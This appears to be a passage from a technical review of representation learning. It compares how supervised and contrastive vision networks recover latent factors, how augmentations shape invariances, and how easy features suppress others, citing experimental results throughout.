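The first experiments used artificial data from the cluster model. With five latent coordinates, 100 classes and a concentration of 10, a linear map from a supervised network's output explained 99.8% of the variation in the latent points. The table shows the results when Reizinger and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Change | R² (%) |
|---|---|
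| 10 coordinates | 97.2 |
| 20 coordinates | 82.1 |
| 10 classes | 97.5 |
| 10,000 classes | 99.8 |
| Concentration of 50 | 65.5 |
| Gaussian clusters | 99.6 |
| Laplace clusters, which have heavier tails | 85.4 |

DIET scored about 99% in the basic setting and 93% with ten coordinates. In both settings, it recovered the class centres from its weight vectors almost perfectly. The supervised network recovered the latent points better than DIET in nearly every setting, so coarser labels did no harm. With ten classes for 10 or 20 coordinates, fewer than the theorem requires, DIET's recovery was very poor.

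The theorem applies to the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, which training on 1,000 samples may not reach. Reizinger and colleagues explain the failure at high concentration by arguing that a network can nearly solve the classification task with a rough estimate of the latent points. After that, the gradient is too small, compared with the noise from sampling batches, to refine that estimate. In line with this explanation, larger batches improved recovery.

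A more recent theorem, from Zhou and Klindt's *Complete or Sparse* (2026), drops the bell-curve assumption and assumes only that the class probabilities are a softmax of a linear function of the factors. If the network has at least as many outputs as there are independent directions in the latent space that affect these probabilities, the part of its output that the classifier uses is a linear function of the factors. The rest of the output can be anything. With fewer outputs, the best network is generally nonlinear. In the paper's experiments, the labels depended on eight directions. Nonlinear encoders reached a lower loss than linear ones with two, four or six outputs, and both kinds matched the true probabilities almost exactly with eight or ten.

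Supervised training is thus sure to preserve a factor only if it helps to predict the label, just as SimCLR is sure to preserve one only if it helps to predict the partner. If no label depends on colour, the loss favours neither keeping nor removing it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) uses a simple construction to show that the loss does not favour removing such a factor. If an extra number, such as the image's average redness, is added to the representation and the classifier ignores it, every prediction stays the same, but the representation is no longer invariant to colour.

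This makes the next experiment by Reizinger and colleagues hard to interpret. They trained networks to classify the objects in five standard datasets of simple or rendered images with known factors, then used linear maps to predict other factors from the representation. In one dataset, predictions from a ResNet-18's representation had a correlation of 0.99 with object size, compared with 0.21 for predictions from raw pixels. For horizontal position in photographs of a real robot arm, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.14.

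These are large improvements, but the theorem does not account for them. In dSprites, for example, every shape appears at every position, so position does not help predict the label, and cross-entropy does not reward the network for keeping it. The recovery may come from the architecture instead. Reizinger and colleagues compared the networks with raw pixels but not with untrained networks, which would have been a useful control.

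They did include untrained networks in a test on ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet photographs in which people have marked how each differs from a typical member of its class, for example in pose, texture or brightness. Linear classifiers predicted most of the 17 factors better than chance from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained with labels. They could also predict some factors, such as whether a photograph was unusually dark, from the untrained networks or the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues note that the marked factors are probably not the true latent variables, and describe the results as supporting evidence. Beating chance is a much weaker result than the near-perfect recovery in the artificial data.

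### Why the same loss can also make classes collapse

The recovery theorem and neural collapse both describe networks that minimise cross-entropy, but they seem to contradict each other. In neural collapse, all images of a class end up at nearly the same point. A network that puts every dog at one point has lost whatever distinguished the dogs, yet under the theorem their latent points remain readable.

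Neural collapse and the cluster model make different assumptions about the labels. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels among the conditions for neural collapse, along with balanced classes and no more classes than the embedding dimension plus one. In the cluster model, the labels are uncertain because each class's bell curve covers the whole sphere. Any latent point could belong to any class, and two dog images can have different probabilities of being a dog.

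Suppose that half the photographs are clear pictures of dogs, with a 99% chance of the label "dog" and a 1% chance of "wolf". The other half show dogs that look like wolves, with a 60% chance of "dog". The lowest possible loss is 0.36. A network that maps all the photographs to one point must give them all the same probabilities, so its lowest loss is 0.51, at 79.5% dog. To reach the minimum, the representation has to show how much each animal looks like a wolf.

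Now suppose that every photograph certainly shows a dog. The network can map them all to one point without increasing its loss. The recovery proof also no longer applies, because its main equation requires finite weights to match the logarithm of the ratio between two true probabilities, which is now infinite. Training can always lower the loss slightly by increasing the weights, but a penalty on large weights gives the problem a finite solution. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) cites a proof that, in certain cases, every such solution is collapsed if the training procedure can place each image at any point.

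When labels are certain, the true rule for assigning them does not depend on differences within a class. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) uses this to show that a network that recovers the true rule must be invariant to those differences in both its representation and its output.

All the classes in the cluster model overlap, so an image's label is never completely certain. If the centres of the dog and bicycle clusters are 60 degrees apart, an image at the centre of the dog cluster is 12 times as likely to be a dog as a bicycle at a concentration of 5, 148 times as likely at 10, and 72 billion times as likely at 50. At 50, the labels are practically certain, and the gradient carries almost no information about where an image lies within its cluster. This fits the drop in R² to 65.5% at that concentration.

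*Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (2024) reports a similar case in a study of neural collapse. A ResNet-18 learned to separate two classes of artificial images drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to CIFAR-10 photographs. The distributions overlap mathematically, and in one version they had the same mean. The network still showed neural collapse, but it also classified 99.9% of test images correctly, so the labels were nearly certain given the images.

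A real training set normally contains each photograph once, with one label, so a photo labelled "dog" carries no sign that another person would have called the animal a wolf. A flexible network can fit all these labels exactly and collapse the training images, even though the classes overlap in the world. The recovery theorem applies to networks that minimise the average loss over all possible images and labels, which this one does not. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) found evidence in *Memorization-Dilation* that memorising wrong labels weakens the collapse.

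Reizinger and colleagues found that R² hardly fell when they replaced up to 80% of the labels with random ones. They attribute this to the noise being the same for all classes, which they think leaves the best scores unchanged. That explanation isn't quite right, because with 80% noise and C classes, a true probability p becomes 0.2p + 0.8/C, and the logarithm of the ratio between two such probabilities is no longer a linear function of the latent point. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover noisy labels, and the result is evidence that recovery works under broader conditions than the proof assumes.

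Unlike uncertain labels, DIET's label smoothing makes the targets less certain by the same amount for every view, so the targets contain no information about where a view lies within a cluster. If each view of a photograph could only have come from that photograph, the smoothed loss is lowest when all its views get identical probabilities. Minimizing the loss then doesn't require the network to keep the factors that distinguish those views. For DIET to recover such factors from the loss alone, views of different photographs must overlap, as they do in the cluster model.

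## What invariances trained networks have

Since the true factors behind photographs are unknown, researchers alter a photograph in a known way, for example by rotating it or shifting its colours, and measure how much the network's output changes. They also train probes to detect the alteration from the output.

### Why SimCLR needs both cropping and colour distortion

Chen and colleagues trained SimCLR with seven augmentations, one at a time and in pairs. ImageNet photographs differ in size, so they first took one random crop of each and resized it. They then applied the augmentations being tested to one copy of the crop and left the other unchanged. Augmenting only one copy lowers accuracy overall, but it let them compare augmentations other than cropping. The figures are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet, in percent.

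| Augmentation | Alone | After cropping | After colour distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 33.1 | – | 55.8 |
| Colour distortion | 18.8 | 56.3 | – |
| Cutting out a patch | 25.6 | 33.9 | 35.5 |
| Edge filter | 4.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 |
| Noise | 9.8 | 39.9 | 11.4 |
| Blur | 2.6 | 35.0 | 16.5 |
| Rotation | 2.6 | 30.2 | 20.8 |

With blur alone, the two views of an image differ only in sharpness, so the network can match them using almost any feature, without learning about objects. Cropping combined with colour distortion outperformed every other pair of augmentations by about 10 points.

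Chen and colleagues suspect that cropping alone fails because a network can match crops by their overall colours without recognising anything in them. They plotted histograms of pixel intensity for several crops of two photographs. Crops of the same photograph had similar histograms, and the two photographs had clearly different ones. Something similar happened with the background hue in the rendered scenes of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Colour distortion makes overall colour an unreliable clue. Adding the edge filter to cropping also helped a lot, and that filter removes most of the colour information.

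Increasing colour distortion from an eighth of the standard strength to the full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered the supervised network's from 77.0% to 75.7%. This makes sense if augmentations make colour a poor guide to the answer for SimCLR, as labels already do for the supervised network.

### What the projector removes

The rotation probe showed that SimCLR's backbone keeps much more information about an augmentation than its projector does. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with noise and edge filtering, adding each in turn to the training augmentations.

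| Question for the probe | Guessing | Backbone | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the view contain added noise? | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Has an edge filter altered the view? | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |
| Is the view in colour or greyscale? | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |

Greyscale is an exception, since grey views can still be identified from the projector's output. SimCLR shifts hues by at most a fifth of the colour wheel in either direction, so hue probably still helps to match two coloured views, but a grey view has no hue.

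The backbone keeps more information than the projector because the loss is computed only from the projector's output. If the backbone's output includes a teapot's orientation and the projector ignores it, the loss is the same as if the backbone had never computed the orientation. The loss therefore rewards invariance in the projector's output and affects the backbone's invariance only indirectly. Discarding the projector gives users the representation from before most of the information is removed.

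Other results support this account. When Chen and colleagues trained without a projector, so that the loss acted directly on the backbone's output, probe accuracy fell by more than 10 points. They also found that the matrix of a linear projector with as many outputs as inputs had only a few large eigenvalues, so it nearly erased all but a few directions. Rusak and colleagues could read out augmentations less accurately from the projector's output than from the backbone's.

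However, the loss does not guarantee that the backbone will keep a factor, and the rotation probe was far from perfect even on the backbone's output.

### Occlusion and viewpoint

Augmentations such as blur are artificial. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, measured invariance to changes that objects undergo in the world, such as being partly hidden or turned around.

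They treated each number in a network's output as a detector that fires when its value passes a threshold. With 1,000 equally common objects, they set the threshold so the detector fired on one image in 1,000. A perfect teapot detector would then fire on every image of the teapot and on nothing else. For each object or class, they collected images in which only one condition varied, such as the viewing angle, and measured how often each detector fired on them. The score is the average for the ten best detectors, and a score of 100 means all ten fired on every one of these images. Because the threshold limits how often a detector fires overall, it has to be both invariant and selective to score well.

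The comparison covers three ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one with labels and two with contrastive methods, MoCo-v2 and PIRL. MoCo-v2 uses augmentations similar to SimCLR's and stores negatives from earlier batches in a queue. PIRL matches a photograph to a copy that has been cut into a grid and shuffled.

| What varies between the images | Labels | MoCo-v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the object is hidden | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
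| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Which object of the same kind | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive networks did better only on occlusion. Cropping hides part of an object, so a network that matches crops learns to handle missing parts. No standard augmentation shows the back of a teapot, but a labelled dataset contains teapots photographed from many sides under one label. Contrastive training also treats two different teapots as negatives, which may explain the last row. Most of these gaps are only a few points.

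Purushwalkam and Gupta argued that cropping works partly because most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre, so two crops usually show parts of the same object. But in a photograph of a living room, one crop might show a couch and another a refrigerator, and the loss would pull their embeddings together.

To test this, they trained MoCo-v2 on about 118,000 images from each of three sources: COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each; single objects cut out of COCO; and a tenth of ImageNet. They then fitted linear classifiers to recognise objects. On test images that each showed one cut-out object, mean average precision (a measure of classification quality) was 71.9 for the network trained on full COCO scenes, 75.3 for the one trained on cut-out objects and 73.9 for the one trained on ImageNet. On whole test photographs, the network trained on full scenes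 beat the one trained on cut-out objects by 64.4 to 59.6, perhaps because it could use the surroundings as a clue. The cut-out images also contain fewer pixels, so the two COCO sources differ in more than the number of objects per image. The results support the argument, but the gap of only about 3 points on single-object images also shows that cropping still works reasonably well on cluttered scenes.

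Purushwalkam and Gupta then used video to get more natural variation. They tracked regions through a video and paired views of the same region at least 40 frames apart as positives. Compared with MoCo-v2 trained on single frames from the same videos, this raised the viewpoint score from 81.6 to 85.0 and ImageNet accuracy from 30.3% to 36.5%. Pairing whole frames without tracking also raised the viewpoint score but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy.

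### Which invariances help which tasks

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained three copies of MoCo-v2 on ImageNet to connect invariances to later tasks. One used the standard augmentations, one used only crops and flips, and one used only colour changes, greyscale and blur.

A network's invariance to a change can be measured by the cosine similarity between its outputs for an image and for an altered version. Rotating the image gave an average similarity of 0.70 for a network trained on crops and flips, 0.45 for the standard network and 0.09 for one trained on colour and blur. Shifting the hue reversed the order, giving 0.42, 0.93 and 0.99. None of the networks had seen rotations in training, so invariance to crops and flips seems to carry over to other changes of position.

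It also carried over to real changes. For objects photographed on a turntable, the similarity between viewpoints was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.64 in the same order. When the colour temperature of the light changed, the similarity was 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. But an untrained network scored 0.90 on the colour temperature test, so a high similarity is not strong evidence of learned invariance.

They then fitted linear models for several tasks. The table gives accuracy for the two classification tasks and R² for locating human joints and facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes.

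| Network | CIFAR-10 | Flower species | Facial landmarks (300W dataset) | Body pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Standard augmentations | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Crops and flips | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Colour and blur | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| All three contrastive networks combined | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

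The network trained with colour and blur augmentations was by far the best at finding facial landmarks, which requires predicting positions. The networks trained with labels or crops did worse on this task than an untrained one. On body pose, however, the standard network did best among the single networks, so sensitivity to position is not all that matters.

The network trained on colour changes without crops did no better on flowers than an untrained one. The lack of crops is probably at least as much to blame as the colour changes. Colour helps to identify flowers, but the standard network also trained on colour changes and scored 0.83, and SimCLR does poorly without crops.

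Joining the outputs of the three networks gave good results on every task. Joining the outputs of three standard networks gave only 0.52 on facial landmarks, so the gain did not come just from having a longer output.

### Choosing augmentations is choosing tasks

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, gave this dependence on the task a precise form in the InfoMin principle. If y is the answer to the later task, the best views v₁ and v₂ of an image x have the lowest mutual information I(v₁; v₂) that still satisfies

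I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

The constraint requires each view to contain all the information in the image about the answer. If the views share less than this, the network loses information that the task needs, and if they share more, it keeps irrelevant detail, which can make a classifier generalise worse. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the views share more information.

Tian and colleagues found such curves in several experiments. In one, the two views were 64-pixel patches from the same high-resolution photograph, shifted apart diagonally by 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on two later classification tasks peaked at a shift of 128 pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy also peaked at intermediate strengths of cropping and colour distortion. They estimated shared information with the InfoNCE bound, which is unreliable as an absolute measure, but they used the same networks within each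 comparison. Guided by the principle, they designed stronger augmentations that raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 73.0%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR.

Tian and colleagues used videos of a handwritten digit moving over a photograph to show how much depends on the task. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single image that shared only the digit, only the background or only the digit's position with a later frame. They then trained linear models on the frozen networks.

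| What the views share | Errors on the digit | Errors on the background | Error in position (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |

Guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time on either ten-way classification. Each network did well only on the task whose factor the views shared. But networks did not always learn the factors that the views shared. When the views shared all three factors, the network learned mostly the background. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) found that small networks partly lost factors that both views shared, while the training loss kept falling.

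Tian and colleagues also trained a network to create the views by converting images to a new colour space and splitting the channels between the two views. When trained only to reduce the information the views shared, the network usually removed too much, and results varied between runs. Adding 5,000 labelled images to guide what it kept raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0% for RGB images.

A designer who does not know the later task could instead keep several sets of invariances at once. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this with leave-one-out contrastive learning. Each photograph yields an anchor and several other views. One view has the anchor's rotation but new colours, another has its colours but a new rotation, and in another everything differs. A separate projector handles each kind of match. The rotation projector treats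 the view with the anchor's rotation as the positive, and the photograph's other views and views of other photographs as negatives. It can match the anchor to its positive only if the shared backbone preserves rotation.

Adding random rotation to MoCo's augmentations cut a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the rotation from 61.1% to 43.3%. The probe reached 65.2% with leave-one-out training. Object classification accuracy on ImageNet100 was 81.0% for MoCo without rotation, 79.4% for MoCo with rotation, and 80.2% for leave-one-out training.

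Xiao and colleagues also tried rotating both views of a pair by the same angle. Rotation then helps identify the partner, so the best similarity should depend on rotation. But the probe scored only 45.5%. Perhaps the network gained little by encoding rotation, since knowing which of four angles was used rules out few candidates once the network can recognise the image.

Leave-one-out training with colour and rotation scored 44.0% on a dataset of 1,010 species, while ordinary MoCo scored 36.2%. Separate embeddings explain only part of this gain. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo all the same augmentations and several projectors, it scored 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for the matching version of their method. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapted the idea to music, using SimCLR's training procedure.

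### Whether large datasets replace augmentations

These experiments used at most 1.3 million images. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) trained DINOv2 on up to 142 million in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. DINOv2's standard augmentations are similar to SimCLR's, but its loss is different. It trains one network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image, and to predict that copy's output for hidden patches.

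The study compared four settings. In the first, each crop got its own colour changes and blur. In the second, all crops of an image shared the same changes, so colour could still be used to match them. The third used only crops at random scales, and the fourth used only crops at a fixed scale. The figures come from linear models on top of a large vision transformer trained on 142 million images.

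| Augmentations | ImageNet accuracy | Species accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each crop | 84.4 | 73.6 | 45.6 |
| Shared by all crops | 84.0 | 73.6 | 44.8 |
| Crops at random scales | 83.5 | 71.1 | 44.4 |
| Crops at a fixed scale | 83.4 | 71.4 | 43.5 |

Colour changes and blur added about one point of accuracy on ImageNet, whereas SimCLR loses 27.6 points without them, according to figures that Moutakanni and colleagues cite. Colour changes and blur mattered more on smaller datasets. The gap between separate and shared augmentations was 1.3 points after training on 1.3 million images and 0.4 after training on 142 million.

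Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by adding variety to a small dataset, and that enforcing invariance is secondary. In line with this, networks trained on plain crops got worse with longer training on the small dataset, which suggests overfitting. The formula for the best similarity cannot explain this, because it contains the probabilities of views but not the number of training images. The advantage of augmentations also grew with network size, from 0.6 points for the smaller networks to 1.5 for the largest.

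Their measurements complicate the claim about invariance, however. They took 16 augmented views of an image and computed the average similarity between the outputs, which was 0.69 with standard training, 0.64 with shared augmentations and 0.56 with fixed-scale crops. Scaled by the similarity of unrelated images, the scores were 2.69, 2.62 and 2.44. The networks trained on fixed-scale crops were only slightly less invariant than those with standard training. Good representations may still need some invariance that the network can acquire in other ways.

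Removing the hand-designed augmentations sometimes helped on new kinds of images. Fixed-scale crops beat the standard augmentations on five of six satellite and medical datasets, by up to 2.5 points. They scored 4.8 points higher on traffic signs but 3.2 points lower on logos. Removing only the colour changes and blur lowered the traffic-sign score by 4.0 points, so the gain on traffic signs came from dropping the random scaling.

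Training settings also mattered. On 1.3 million images with random-scale crops, DINOv2 scored 49.6% with settings tuned for large datasets and 78.7% with settings tuned for small ones. Changing only the learning rate accounted for most of the difference. Some earlier evidence that augmentations are indispensable may therefore reflect poor tuning. But even the simplest augmentation setup used cropping and hidden patches, so people still chose which views to link. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO and DINOv2, augmented views remain a key part of most methods of this kind.

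### Invariances of current vision models

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) show the influence of augmentations in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, a comparison of 47 networks. They made changes to ImageNet images that people hardly notice, such as varying the strength of JPEG compression, and trained linear probes to detect the setting. For many networks trained to match images with captions, such as CLIP, the probes were over 80% accurate on compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would score 17% to 33%. Accuracy was generally lowest for self-supervised networks, including DINOv2 and MoCo-v3.

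These traces can affect a search for similar images. On average, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not) with CLIP, and 54.1% with DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues' experiments suggest that caption-trained models are more sensitive to these traces because their training lacks strong augmentations. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison alone does not establish the cause.

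Rotation shows the opposite pattern. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares image features before and after rotation and finds that similarity falls most steeply for DINOv2, and less for the caption-trained SigLIP and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. DINOv2's augmentations include flips but no rotations, so it isn't trained to be invariant to rotation. But the comparison uses raw similarities, and the typical similarity between unrelated images may differ from model to model.

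Some newer models cope well with changes of viewpoint, a weakness that Purushwalkam and Gupta found in earlier models in 2020. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests whether models can segment an object from a new angle. DINOv3 did best, followed by DINOv2 and DINO, while SigLIP2 did much worse. None of these models was trained explicitly to handle changes of viewpoint. The test uses features of image patches instead of whole images, so it doesn't show that DINOv3 would beat a supervised network on the 2020 test.

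The loss of information near the end of a network also persists. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) probes each layer of several models for the information needed to tell whether two pictures show the same object from different angles. For realistic scenes, the early and middle layers did well, but most models lost the information towards the final layers. DINOv3 was the exception, possibly because its training includes an extra loss term that stabilises the features of individual patches.

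## What the loss and the augmentations leave undetermined

The argument that augmentations determine what a network ignores applies to the best possible similarity function. A trained network may fall well short of it, and in some settings very different representations reach the same lowest loss. In both cases, something other than the loss and the augmentations determines what the network keeps.

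### Easy features that suppress others

Feature suppression occurs when a model fails to learn a factor that both views share because an easier shared factor is enough to match them, as when SimCLR matches crops by their colours. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied it by adding a competing feature to each image.

One test used a few random bits as the clue. Each bit filled an extra channel of the image, alongside red, green and blue, and stayed the same in both views. A few bits were enough to stop the network from learning handwritten digits. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and changing the contrastive loss or the batch size didn't prevent it. The bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input.

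Ten bits can form 1,024 patterns, so in a batch of 1,024 images an anchor shares its pattern with about one other image. The bits alone are then nearly enough to solve the matching task. To prevent this, a designer would have to double the batch size for each extra bit.

In another test, Chen, Luo and Li pasted copies of a handwritten digit onto each ImageNet photograph before augmenting it, and varied how many different digit images they used. Using more digit images makes it easier to tell from the digit which photograph a view came from. As the number increased, SimCLR's representation became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. A network trained with ImageNet labels on the same pictures hardly got worse at recognising objects.

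In the clearest test, each canvas held two handwritten digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives a linear probe's percentage accuracy on the fixed-size digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| 50 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.2 |
| 60 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
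| 70 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 99.0 |

At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other digit was three times as wide, compared with an untrained network, which scored about 17%. It always recognised the large digit with at least 97% accuracy. SimCLR still scored about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in one image is not a problem in itself.

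The augmentations were the same in every row. If the two digits are independent, each adds its own term to the best similarity, and the small digit's term does not depend on the size of its neighbour. These networks therefore did not learn the best similarity. One likely reason is that a large digit is usually enough to pick out the partner among 2,047 candidates, which brings the loss close to its minimum and leaves little gradient for learning anything else.

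### Several representations with the same loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that a network can ignore a feature the augmentations preserve and still have the lowest possible loss, so better training would not always help. Suppose images vary in colour and shape, augmentation changes neither, and each feature is spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embeddings. A network that outputs only the colour and one that outputs only the shape both give all views of an image the same embedding and spread the embeddings evenly, so both are perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform.

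The premise that the network can produce the best similarity does not always hold. When views of different images never coincide, cosine similarity cannot reach the best scores, and more than one representation gets as close to them as possible.

Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 networks with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower contrastive loss were better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture. Seven networks trained on photographs with pasted digits showed a similar conflict between recognising digits and objects. Lowering the temperature improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

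To reduce this trade-off, they subtracted a small number ε from the anchor's similarity to its partner and added ε to its similarity to each negative before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.2 and with ε = 0.1, each negative counts 2.7 times as much relative to the partner. A clue that barely separates the partner from the negatives no longer gives a low loss, so the network can lower the loss by learning other clues. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one improved the learning of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures they tried. Accuracy on ImageNet100 rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%.

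In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied which of the equally good solutions training tends to reach. They analysed a linear network trained with the spectral contrastive loss. Its inputs have a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), background features such as grass, and noise. The inputs have many more dimensions than there are training views, so the training data don't fully determine the weights, and many networks reach the minimum loss.

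When the embedding has too few outputs for all the features and the class feature varies less than the others, some minimisers still learn the class, but the one with the smallest weights drops it completely. Xue and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions, and in their simulations it dropped the class feature once a background feature varied more.

Larger embeddings should help in this case. In a test on CIFAR-100 with one added random bit, accuracy on the 100 classes rose from 11.7% to 38.5% as the network got wider. Widening increased the capacity of the whole network as well as the size of the embedding, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reduced suppression. The paper also proves that no embedding size is enough if each image has a unique background that augmentation preserves while slightly disturbing the class feature. The remedy there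 is a better augmentation, which fits the invariance account well.

### Augmentation as feature dropout

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) proposes that augmentations may help mainly by disrupting easy clues often enough for the network to learn harder ones, rather than by teaching invariance.

Colour distortion is a common augmentation, but it alters colours needed to identify birds. Repeated brightness shifts turn any photograph completely black or white, so a network exactly invariant to them would have to treat all photographs alike. Anyone who wanted invariance to hue could convert every image to greyscale, but people avoid this because colour is useful.

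The invariance account is consistent with these points if invariance can be partial. Moderate colour distortion should leave some colour information, while greyscale conversion removes all of it. SimCLR also shifts brightness only once per view, and a long chain of unlikely coincidences has little effect. The objections still count against all-or-nothing results such as the content and style theorem.

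Tamkin and colleagues' controlled experiments are harder to rebut. The researchers overlaid CIFAR-10 photographs with random shapes, digits or letters, and mixed recordings of spoken digits with background noise. They then trained SimCLR while removing the added element from a varying fraction of the inputs. Removing it more often improved recognition of the original objects or sounds, and at moderate rates the network learned both the original and the added features well.

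The overlaid digit is independent of the photograph, so the photograph contributes the same amount to the best similarity however often the digit disappears. A network at the minimum would therefore learn objects no better with digit dropout. The experiments thus limit how far conclusions about the minimum apply to real networks, because the order and speed of learning matter for those networks.

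A theorem about a linear network explains the effect. Adding noise to one feature lowers its correlation between the two views. If the network has partly learned that feature, the next step of gradient descent then improves the other, less well learned features more than it would have without the noise. Intuitively, the gradient for an anchor shrinks as its partner's probability approaches 1. The noise lowers that probability and leaves more gradient for the other features. The proof assumes small weights and covers one training step at a time.

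Tamkin and colleagues also tested viewmaker networks, which learn to alter images to make matching as hard as possible, within a fixed limit on how much they can change. These networks often drew over the added digits and letters, destroying information that one of the later tasks needed. The table compares the percent accuracy reached with these networks and with SimCLR's standard augmentations.

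| Training images | Objects, viewmaker | Objects, standard | Added element, viewmaker | Added element, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 alone | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
| With shapes | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| With letters | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

With digits, the viewmaker gave better results on both tasks, although its views often hid the digit. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, such as lipstick and hair colour, the average F1 score was 0.51 with the viewmaker and 0.33 with standard augmentations. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled ones, because the two kinds of augmentation differ in many ways besides how often they destroy a feature.

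### Guarantees that ignore the architecture

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the loss does not indicate how useful a representation is. Each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label depends only on the first few entries. The augmentation leaves those entries unchanged and multiplies all the others by a single random number between 0 and 1. It looks ideal because it changes only entries that don't affect the label.

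However, shrinking a number does not change its sign, so every view still determines the whole input. A flexible network can therefore give each input its own embedding and arrange the embeddings without regard to the label.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Useless, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Multilayer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
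| Multilayer network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear network has the highest loss and by far the best accuracy of the trained networks. It cannot compute signs, so using the shrunken numbers at all causes a mismatch between views. Its loss is therefore lowest when it relies on the numbers needed to predict the label.

Saunshi and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If no two inputs share a view, rearranging the embeddings among the inputs need not raise the loss, and some rearrangement leaves almost no information about a given yes-or-no label. With N inputs and d outputs, the error in predicting that label is at least 1/2 minus a term of order √(d log N / N). For 1.28 million images and 128 outputs, that term is about 0.04, up to a constant factor. A guarantee based only on the augmentations, the embedding size and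 the value of the loss therefore can't ensure accuracy much better than guessing.

Whether this applies to photographs depends on how much their views overlap. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of one class a new view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. When views are this easy to trace, the bound of HaoChen and colleagues guarantees almost nothing, because it divides by a quantity that is at most about 0.01. But the bound concerns all possible photographs, and 5,000 images are a tiny sample of those.

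The networks behave as the theory predicts when overlap is impossible. Saunshi and colleagues added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image that identify its source in every view. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, a network of fully connected layers, used these pixels to reach a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but their representations were little better than guessing for classifying objects. The ResNet did not rely on the pixels and classified objects well, though its loss was far from the minimum. All measurements used unseen images, so overfitting does not explain the failures. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations and no added pixels, the three architectures performed alike.

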